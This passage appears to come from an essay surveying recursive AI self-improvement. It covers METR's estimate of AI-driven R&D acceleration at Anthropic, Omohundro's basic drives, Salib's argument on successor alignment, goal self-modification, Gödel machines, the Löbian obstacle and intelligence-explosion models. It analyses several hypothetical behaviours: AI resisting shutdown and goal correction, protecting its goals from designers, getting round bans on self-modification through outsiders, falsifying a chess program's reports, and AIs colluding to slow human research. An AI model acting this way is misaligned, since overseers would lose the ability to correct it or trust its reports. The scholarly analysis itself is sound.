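Two papers are a very small sample, and an agent that produced acceptable work half of the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The budget was also a sixth of what Anthropic's agents spent on the supervision problem, and a newer model might do better. The original authors know their questions best, but they may also have firm views about how to answer them. The result is good evidence that the agents weren't reliable researchers, but it can't establish how often they would succeed.

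A harder test would give an agent a research question that experts had already answered in unpublished work, and have those experts judge whether the agent's paper was good enough. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and it would have to work out for itself what counted as progress. One or two questions wouldn't be enough, because an agent that produced acceptable papers half the time would fail on both of two questions a quarter of the time.

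### An outside look at Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's progress from outside, using data on both public and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team wanted to know whether AI was making the company's models improve faster, not just making its staff feel busier.

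The main measure in METR's report was a single score that combines many benchmarks. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company had made about two years of progress at the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the reason.

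METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the additional progress, AI contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 years of progress at the old pace each year. Without it, Anthropic would make about 1.2 years' worth of progress per year instead of 1.9. On this rough calculation, AI assistance accounts for a little over a third of the company's present progress, far less than one might guess from AI's share of the code.

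The estimate is uncertain even without the question of how to divide the credit. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI research agents do best, so a model could raise the score by improving quickly at those tasks even if it improved slowly at everything else.

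Staff who used the strongest internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the models were improving only twice as fast. The staff may have overestimated the benefit, as people in earlier surveys seem to have done, or they may have finished their own tasks much faster and then waited for computing power or for somebody to review the results. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

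Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies go faster too.

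Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

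### Labour without the decisions

In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues concluded that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A company could have an undisclosed system that does either, but METR's report a few weeks later, which drew on unreleased models, makes that less likely in Anthropic's case. Anthropic employees told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish's summary was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

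Each new Claude model is nevertheless a successor in the sense used since the first section, because an earlier model built part of it. But people at Anthropic still run the loop. They write the specification, choose among the designs and judge whether the new model is good enough to replace the old one, while Claude supplies a large and growing part of the labour. The fixed server would do nearly the opposite, making all the decisions and paying people for their labour.

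## Would a program choose to build a successor, and could it trust one?

Claude helps build its own successors because people at Anthropic tell it to. Once the fixed server's founders had left, nobody would tell the server to build a successor. It would build a better machine only if it had a standing instruction to do so, or some other goal that a better machine would help it achieve.

The programs described so far have mostly followed instructions. A server in the EternalSeedBox network creates a child when it can afford one because its designers wrote that rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself because people put it in a loop that prompts it to. A server might instead be told only to translate as many old books as possible over the next ten years. If it ordered a faster computer, its reason would be *instrumental*: the computer would be a means of translating more books. One could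 test which kind of program a server runs by deleting every mention of improvement from its instructions and seeing whether it still orders the new machine.

"Want" and "fear" are shorthand here. A program wants something, in this sense, if it reliably chooses actions that bring that thing about.

### Why most goals favour a better machine

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), argued that any sufficiently powerful AI will try to improve itself. An AI acts to achieve its goals, and improving itself makes all of its later actions more effective, so almost any goal gives it a reason to improve.

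How strong the reason is depends on how long the program expects to keep working. Suppose that it has *N* days left, that an improvement takes *d* days during which it does no other work, and that it then works *k* times as fast. The improvement pays for itself if

*k*(*N* − *d*) > *N*, or equivalently *N* > *kd*/(*k* − 1).

If the upgrade takes 60 days and makes the translation server 30% faster, it is worthwhile only if the server has more than 260 days of work ahead of it. The server should therefore upgrade for a ten-year job but not for a six-month one. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the example of a machine with a life of 100 years that spends ten of them building faster hardware. If it achieves nothing else in those ten years, the new hardware has to be only about 11% faster to justify the wait.

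Omohundro applied the same reasoning to the goal itself. If somebody changed the server's goal to solving crosswords, it would stop translating books, which is a terrible result judged by its current goal. So it has a reason to prevent the change and to make sure any successor has the goal of translating books too. It also has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire money and computing power. A ban on changing its own code might not stop it from adopting a new design, because it could put that design into a separate program or hire outsiders to do the work.

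The argument assumes that the program maximises *expected utility*. For each action, such a program multiplies the value it gives each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Omohundro expected self-improving programs to become like this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, a program might prefer supplier A's memory to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, and pay $1 for each swap. After three swaps it has the memory it started with and $3 less. A program that noticed this loss would have a reason to correct its preferences.

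Current agents don't always notice their own costly inconsistencies. Claudius lost its shop money by wavering over discount codes, but Anthropic's staff, rather than Claudius, improved the scaffold. A more capable agent might have repaired itself, but the example shows that an agent with a profit goal can stay inconsistent for some time even when it loses money as a result.

Some goals also favour staying small. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. Schmidhuber describes a machine that earns its reward by repeating one simple action as quickly as possible, and might do best to delete most of its own software. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes its drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

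The improved program must also keep the old goal, which is a harder condition to meet. The more recent essay *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* predicts that AIs will improve themselves once they can understand and edit their own weights, or design a more comprehensible AI to replace them. Until then, a program might be able to build a more capable successor without knowing what it would try to do.

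### The machine's own alignment problem

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI may have reason not to improve itself. People worry that an AI more capable than they are might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. A program that builds a more capable successor faces the same risk. If it can't make the successor share its goals, it might do better not to build one.

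Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips. It builds a stronger AI and tells it to collect steel, and the stronger AI starts taking apart the computer its maker runs on. Giving the successor the same goal would not solve the problem if each program values only the paper clips it makes itself, because the two would then compete for steel. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a program for what it does, not for what happens in the world at large.

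Even if both programs share a scoring rule that counts every paper clip, whoever makes it, Salib argues that this isn't enough, because a program may learn a goal that merely went along with high scores in training. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. The second might discover that casting is more efficient, and learn to value casting. It would then make more paper clips but do very little of the bending that the first AI values.

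The effect occurs in real programs. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

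A program could copy its scoring rule exactly, but it would have trouble copying a learned goal, because nobody can yet reliably find one in a program's weights. Salib concludes that making a successor share one's goals is about as hard for an AI as for a person.

Whether an AI holds back depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger and aligning its successor. It holds back only while it can recognise the danger but can't yet align a successor. Salib thinks the abilities will most likely appear in the order recognition, improvement, alignment, because ordinary people can understand the danger, far fewer can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, if the AIs have a say in it.

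That proviso makes the prediction hard to test. Progress at Anthropic has since sped up, but people still choose the goals. The most likely order is also less certain than Salib suggests, because a model that can explain a danger when asked may still not notice it before acting. The small Qwen model that wrecked its own weights could change itself before it could recognise what the change would do.

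### When the objection fails

Salib's argument is strongest when a program trains a new model from scratch or retrains its own weights. It is much weaker for the change the fixed server is most likely to make, which is moving the same weights to a faster computer. That move involves no training in which a different goal could arise.

Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe for the program, but suggests people would probably notice the work needed to get it, which might include building a semiconductor factory. The fixed server would order a computer, as thousands of other customers do. Salib also warns that great speed could change a mind's priorities, because a program running thousands of times faster would find dealing with the slow physical world very frustrating or expensive. That seems unlikely to matter for a computer twice as fast.

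A better file editor or a more efficient way of storing data is also unlikely to change what the program is trying to do. A cautious program could therefore make many small changes and check each one, but the small risks would add up. If each change has a 1% chance of altering the goal, the chance that the goal survives 100 changes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 0.1% per change, it is about 90%.

The program might plan to restore an earlier version if something went wrong. Salib replies that the changed program wouldn't want to go back, because it would now be protecting its new goal. The program could address this by leaving the old version in control of the bank account until the new one had passed a trial. That helps only if the new goal shows in the new version's behaviour before the old one hands over the money.

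An exact copy needs no retraining, so it has the same goal as the original. Whether the two compete depends on how that goal refers to the program that has it. If the server's goal is to increase the balance of one particular account, the copy will pay into that account too. If the goal is to increase "my balance" and the copy opens its own account, the two will compete for customers.

A program may also have a goal that doesn't depend on its own survival. If a successor switches off the translation server and translates ten times as many books, the server's goal is not set back. Salib agrees that a program might accept replacement by a successor that was perfectly aligned with it. But building a successor is a gamble, because the successor might have a different goal.

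Suppose a program achieves 1 if it carries on unimproved, a successor with the right goal achieves *k*, and a successor with the wrong goal achieves nothing and displaces the program. If the successor has the right goal with probability *p*, building it is worthwhile when *pk* > 1. For example, a successor three times as good is worth building if the chance that it has the right goal is more than one in three.

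A program that refuses to build a successor may still be shut down. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. If there is a probability *q* that people will soon replace the program with something that doesn't share its goal, carrying on is worth only 1 − *q*. The condition becomes *pk* > 1 − *q*, assuming that a successor would escape replacement. The likelier replacement is, the riskier a successor the program has reason to build. With *k* = 3 and *q* = 0.7, any chance above 10% of getting the goal right is enough.

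Salib suggests that AIs might avoid this by cooperating to slow down research, including human research. They might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code. But each would have to understand the code it was shown, which is the same unsolved problem that gave it reason to fear a successor.

### Judging the future by present or later goals

Omohundro expected programs to protect their goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when programs would do so. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the *utility function*, or scoring rule, that it will use from then on.

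Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its designers want it to win, but a bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. The question is whether it will use the command.

Suppose that the agent wins 60% of its games now, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would win only 5%. Each game counts 90% as much as the one before it, so an average score of *x* per game adds up to

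*x*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*x*.

The answer depends on how the agent works out what each option is worth.

| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have later | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Change |
| By its present goal, foreseeing its own later play | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | Keep |
| By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Either |

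Everitt and colleagues call the agent in the top row *hedonistic*. They prove that, whatever its original goal, this agent's best policy is to change its utility function to one that always returns 1. The agent in the middle row is *realistic*. If it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original goal. The agent in the bottom row is *ignorant*. It doesn't account for how the change will affect its play, so it might make the change by accident.

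Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for the realistic agent, which correctly predicts the effect of a change and judges that effect by its present goal. Correct prediction isn't enough by itself, because a hedonistic agent that foresaw its own bad play would still give that play the highest score.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change will do, whereas Salib's agent is worried because it doesn't. The proof also doesn't rule out a realistic agent interfering with the information it receives. The chess player might leave its goal alone and alter the chess program to report a win every time. And if the designers wrote the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct the goal.

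A realistic agent might willingly change its goal in one situation, when the world reacts to its choice of goal. The model assumes that this doesn't happen, but in reality a supplier might inspect the server's code and give credit only to programs that value repaying their debts for its own sake. The server might then translate more books by becoming a program that cares a little less about books. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine allows such a change if the new utility function is provably better by the standard of the old one.

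### A machine that waits for proof

The Gödel machine may change itself only after proving that it should. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function, and what is known about its surroundings.

The problem solver gets on with its work while the searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of this statement:

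expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of not switching.

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the searcher. If the machine doesn't switch, the search continues, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. This leads to Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which states that if the axioms are consistent, the machine never accepts a rewrite when waiting for another would have had higher expected utility.

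Some proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine can show that it is worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. But the machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, and there may be many.

Finding the proofs can take a very long time. The initial searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of running time that shrinks with the program's length. If these programs use only two kinds of instruction and the right one is ten instructions long, the search takes roughly 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as long as running that program alone. If it is 100 instructions long, the factor is about 10³⁰. The method is optimal only in the sense that this factor stays the same as the problems get harder.

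The proofs are also only as reliable as their axioms. A proof that a new computer will raise the server's income needs assumptions about prices, customers and delivery. Schmidhuber lets the axioms include probabilities, but somebody still has to supply them, and a rewrite that is provably good under the wrong assumptions may turn out badly in practice.

### Why a proof can't vouch for the next prover

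A deeper problem arises when the successor will also act on proofs. The parent can't check all of the successor's decisions in advance, since a successor whose every move it could predict would be of little use. The parent therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a theorem of the logician Martin Löb makes such trust difficult to justify, a problem they called the *Löbian obstacle*.

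Let T be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if T can prove

"if T proves *P*, then *P* is true",

then T can already prove *P* itself. This is surprising, because the quoted sentence looks like harmless confidence in T.

The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves the quoted sentence, and add to T the assumption that *P* is false. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove *P*, since otherwise *P* would be true. But if T doesn't prove *P*, adding "*P* is false" to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that the assumption that *P* is false contradicts T, so T proves *P*.

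Suppose a parent program acts only when it has proved in T that an action is good, and its goal is to build a child that follows the same rule.

1. The parent reads the child's code and proves that the child will take an action *a* only if T proves "*a* is good".
2. The parent wants to conclude that if the child takes *a*, then *a* is good.
3. To get there, it needs the sentence "if T proves that *a* is good, then *a* is good".
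4. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove that sentence in T only if T already proves that *a* is good.
5. So to approve the child in this way, T would have to prove separately that every action the child might take is good.

Adding a rule that whatever T proves is true doesn't help. If T could prove that rule about itself, Löb's theorem would apply to every sentence, including "0 = 1", so T would prove them all.

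This argument applies even if the child is an exact copy of the parent, or the parent itself tomorrow, with the same goal and no mistakes in its reasoning. While using the same proof system as its child, the parent can't conclude that a statement is true because the child proved it. A Gödel machine has the same problem whenever the value of a rewrite depends on the later machine's proofs being correct. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove that they are.

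### Ways round the obstacle

A parent can trust a child that reasons in a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be an ordinary system, let T₂ add the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, let T₃ add the same axiom about T₂, and so on. A founder that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a child that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. The ninth generation reasons in T₁ and can't approve a child this way, because the sequence has no weaker system. Each child can also prove less than its parent, whereas each of Myhill's machines builds a child that can prove more.

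Designers could also put the rule for accepting changes outside the program's control. Most of the test-based systems in earlier sections work this way. The program then doesn't need to justify the rule, but its self-improvement is limited because it can't replace a bad rule with a better one.

A more promising approach doesn't require certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. They say that an agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent when given the chance, and they look for conditions under which an agent trusts its own later decisions.

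Even without logical obstacles, an agent can have reason to distrust itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it will press red the other time with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) dollars for green and 5*p* dollars for red. It should press red whenever *p* is more than two-thirds, even though pressing green both times would pay twice as much. An agent that might reason its way to red like this would benefit from rewriting itself to always press green.

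Demski and colleagues assume there are no such traps, then sketch a proof that an agent that picks the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand never strictly prefers to modify itself. To trust its later decisions, the agent needs to know only how it will make them, not what they will be. The Löbian obstacle blocks this kind of trust for agents that require proof.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their other assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications. A program that rewrites its whole scaffold breaks both conditions. The agent must also know, or overestimate, how good its best later choice will be before knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The result shows that trust without prediction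 is possible in principle, but no existing agent comes close to meeting its conditions.

### Proof or testing

The self-editing programs built so far avoid these problems by testing their successors. A test needs no axioms about couriers or customers, because the successor can deal with real ones. It can also reveal an improvement that nobody knows how to prove.

But a test covers only what the successor did while somebody was checking. If a successor makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. If it makes 50,000 similar decisions a year, it could still make up to 50 mistakes in that time.

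A good score also doesn't show how well the successor will design the next machine. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that a self-rewriting coding agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would be. They therefore propose judging an agent by its whole line of descent. That is closer to what a Gödel machine tries to prove, but it means building several generations before deciding whether the first was worth building. This is affordable for software but would be ruinously expensive for a server that has to buy hardware for each generation.

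A program could use both proof and testing for different parts of itself. It might prove that its payment code can never spend more than a fixed amount in a day, since that depends on a few hundred lines. It would have to test whether a new model translates well, because nobody can write axioms for a good translation. Neither method would directly reveal the new model's goals.

### Whose goal is it?

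A program can choose how to reach a goal that somebody else gave it. The translation server might decide to buy a computer, write the specification and hire the technician without help, and still translate books only because its founder told it to. The loop requires the program to make these decisions itself, but its purpose can come from someone else.

A program's goal can be its own even if it came from outside, because people don't choose their first goals either. Salib points out that natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but people value food and sex for their own sake, even after learning why they evolved to do so. Similarly, a program may learn a goal that differs from the one its designers rewarded. The AI that collected useless keys had a goal nobody intended, but it would be odd to call that autonomy, because the AI had no way to consider whether keys were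 worth collecting.

The power to change its goals isn't enough to make them a machine's own either. The hedonistic chess player picks its own new goal, but it would have picked the same one whatever it had cared about before. The realistic player resists every temptation to change its goal, but it can't consider whether winning at chess is worth so much effort. A goal would more plausibly be the machine's own if the machine could examine it in light of other things it valued, change it for reasons it could explain, and keep to the result when somebody gave it a different instruction.

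The program's statements are weak evidence of this. The OpenLife agents' prompts called them artificial life, so an agent that talked about survival might only have been following that suggestion. A more informative test would vary the wording, offer the agent money to act against its supposed goal, and check which of its choices stayed the same.

The founder's influence could also fade without any machine deciding to reject it. Suppose the translation server trains a successor and rewards it for the number of pages it translates. The successor learns to value pages, and trains its own successor on a measure that favours short, easy ones. After a few more generations, the machines might be producing millions of pages that no one wants to read, pursuing a goal that neither the founder nor any of the machines chose.

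## Would each generation arrive faster than the last?

Suppose the translation server builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. If every generation takes three years, the tenth machine arrives after thirty years. If the first takes three years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten arrive within six years.

Good expected something like the faster schedule once machines could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there "would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion.

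Good's argument also needs a premise he left out, that the machine's ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. A designer twice as good as its predecessor will still take longer if the next improvement is three times as hard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become scarcer or if one part of the process holds up the rest.

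A feedback loop doesn't by itself make each generation arrive faster than the last. Better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes. Yet chips have improved at a fairly steady rate, and maintaining that rate has taken more and more research.

### Better researchers, harder problems

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the missing premise with AI researchers that write papers. In its example, a fixed set of computers can run one researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the researcher has found enough improvements to double its efficiency, so the same computers can run two.

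Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps doubling.

If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second needs three papers and takes 1.5 months, and the third needs 4.5 papers and takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so any number of them would fit within eight months. In reality, something outside the model would stop the process before then.

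Economists write the same contest as a formula:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

- *A* is the capability of the AI software, measured here by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers.
- *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how well extra effort adds up. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
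- *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

If a fixed number of people do the research, growth slows as *A* rises. But if AI does the research, effort rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows if it is smaller. Suppose *λ* is 0.8 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and the next three doublings take 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months. If *β* is 1.2, each doubling reduces the growth rate to 2^(−0.4), or about 76%, of its previous value, and the next three doublings take 15.8, 20.9 and 27.6 months.

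In this model, better software mainly lets the same computers run more workers. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this makes it a model of a "labour explosion" and not really of an intelligence explosion. Machines could also become cleverer, which might speed up progress further, but nobody has a good way to include this in the formula.

### Estimates on both sides of the line

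Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, *r* = *λ*/*β*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the example with the papers, *r* is about 0.6 when progress slows and 1.7 when it accelerates.

Most recent estimates are uncomfortably close to 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software becomes about 2.51 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grow by a factor of about 2.36. This gives

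*r* = ln 2.51 ÷ ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07,

with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli compares this with a central estimate of 1.2 from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 1.89 for language models from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill warn that the available measures of research effort and results are very imperfect.

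Tadepalli also objects to treating research as a quantity that you can increase just by adding workers. The usual formula implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates AI's efficiency from the share of research tasks it can do at all. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do certain tasks, the research has to wait for people to do them. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to cover more work.

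Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half of the time to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it, and the length AI can manage has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The central figure may be too high because Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Anthropic reports that Claude is much worse at choosing goals than at reaching them, even though choosing a goal may not take long.

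Tadepalli then drew random values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. This figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement and the model leaves out some possible obstacles. The next thing to measure is how fast efficiency grows, because efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the draws, and learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

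Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress without more staff or computers. They calculate that, for this to happen, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and the gain has been rising. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before, which is consistent with this estimate because Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing.

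Software could improve quickly even if each doubling took longer than the last. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after AI takes over all the research takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves by a factor of about 32 in 300 days.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training models. If a company's computers can run only ten experiments a week, a thousand AI researchers with a thousand ideas will mostly be waiting, and adding another thousand would hardly help. Research effort would stop rising with *A*, while ideas would keep getting harder to find.

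Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And the thousand researchers could use their waiting time to choose the ten best ideas, fix bugs beforehand and stop each experiment as soon as the answer was clear.

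These replies only partly resolve the problem. Past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and each new scale may have brought its own easy discoveries. On fixed hardware, those easy discoveries would run out. Eth and Davidson first estimate *r* at 1 to 4, then for this reason lower the range to 0.5 to 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending data from the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily a company replaces workers with computing power when the relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for a lack of computers, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of computers limits research effort, however many researchers there are.

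Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which had become much cheaper relative to wages and which the companies had bought far more of per employee. But the newest models had also become much larger, so a near-full-size experiment had become more expensive relative to wages. When they counted these experiments instead, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

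The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company's computing for research was always a third of its computing for training. A different constant fraction wouldn't change the result, but if the fraction rose or fell over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

So the dispute is largely about how big a useful experiment has to be. If experiments of a fixed size stay informative as models grow, each gain in efficiency lets the company run more of them. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the newest model, more efficient software lets the company train a bigger model but not run more experiments.

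### A step that never gets shorter

*Generation time* is the time from the completion of one machine or model to the completion of its successor. Suppose that a new chip takes 36 months, of which design takes 24 and manufacture, testing and installation take 12. A better designer shortens only the first part. If design becomes *s* times as fast, the generation time in months is

24/*s* + 12.

Making design twice as fast cuts the total to 24 months, and making it ten times as fast cuts it to 14.4. Even if design took no time, a generation would last 12 months, so the gain can never be more than threefold unless something also speeds up the factory.

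If each machine designs twice as fast as the one before it, the generations take 36, 24, 18, 15, 13.5 and 12.75 months, so six fit into ten years, compared with three at the original speed. After that, they arrive almost exactly once a year. Without the fixed 12 months, the generations would take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord credits this calculation to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

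Ord proves more generally that when improvement happens in separate steps, capability can become infinite at a definite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The formula with *λ* and *β* leaves out this condition because it treats improvement as continuous, so it predicts infinite capability at a definite date whenever *λ* is greater than *β*.

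Capability can grow rapidly, and even accelerate, when generations arrive at fixed intervals. If three yearly generations are two, three and four times as capable as their respective parents, capability rises 24-fold in three years. With the interval fixed, the acceleration has to come from bigger improvements in each generation.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that fixed lags of a few years would delay a burst of technological progress but not cancel it. That is right if the lag happens once, before the benefits of the extra research start to appear. The argument is weaker if every generation has to wait for the previous one. A chip company can release chips more often by starting its next design while the factory is still making the last, but nobody can use a new chip's speed until the chip exists.

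Software has slow steps too, such as training a leading model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for instance, the company could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more powerful. Repeating this might greatly shorten training, though Ord considers it highly unlikely that any generation time can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

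In Ord's own picture, the growth rate climbs while machines take over from people, then levels off at a higher rate once the remaining delays limit it. Eventually capability stops rising because the machines reach the limits of their hardware, data or methods.

### Three loops at three speeds

A machine could improve its successor by writing better software for existing chips, designing better chips, or building more of the factories and robots that make chips.

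| | Better software | Better chips | More factories and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Work done per chip | Computing power per chip | Number of chips and machines |
| Time for one round | Seconds for a scaffold, months for a new model | Months for a new design, decades for a new way of printing chips | Weeks to years, depending on the machines |
| Main delay | Experiments and training | Fabrication and testing | Construction, materials and energy |
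| Needs new ideas? | Yes | Yes | Only to speed up |

The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same, as they did for most of the self-editing programs described earlier.

Research has historically produced larger gains in hardware than in software. Eth and Davidson quote estimates that the cost of computing halved five to seven times whenever total research spending doubled, although they suspect this is somewhat too high. On those figures, *r* for chips is several times the value for software. But a new chip design takes months to manufacture, while a software improvement can be used the same day. Over a year or two, the software loop could easily make more progress despite its lower returns.

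Progress in one loop also helps the others. If a shortage of computers limits experiments, the software loop may stall until the other two provide more computing power.

Building more of the same machine needs no new ideas at all. In a model by J. Storrs Hall, a researcher on molecular manufacturing, a replicator consists of *s* basic assembly operations and has *n* working units that each carry out *a* operations a second. It therefore takes

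*g* = *s*/(*na*) seconds

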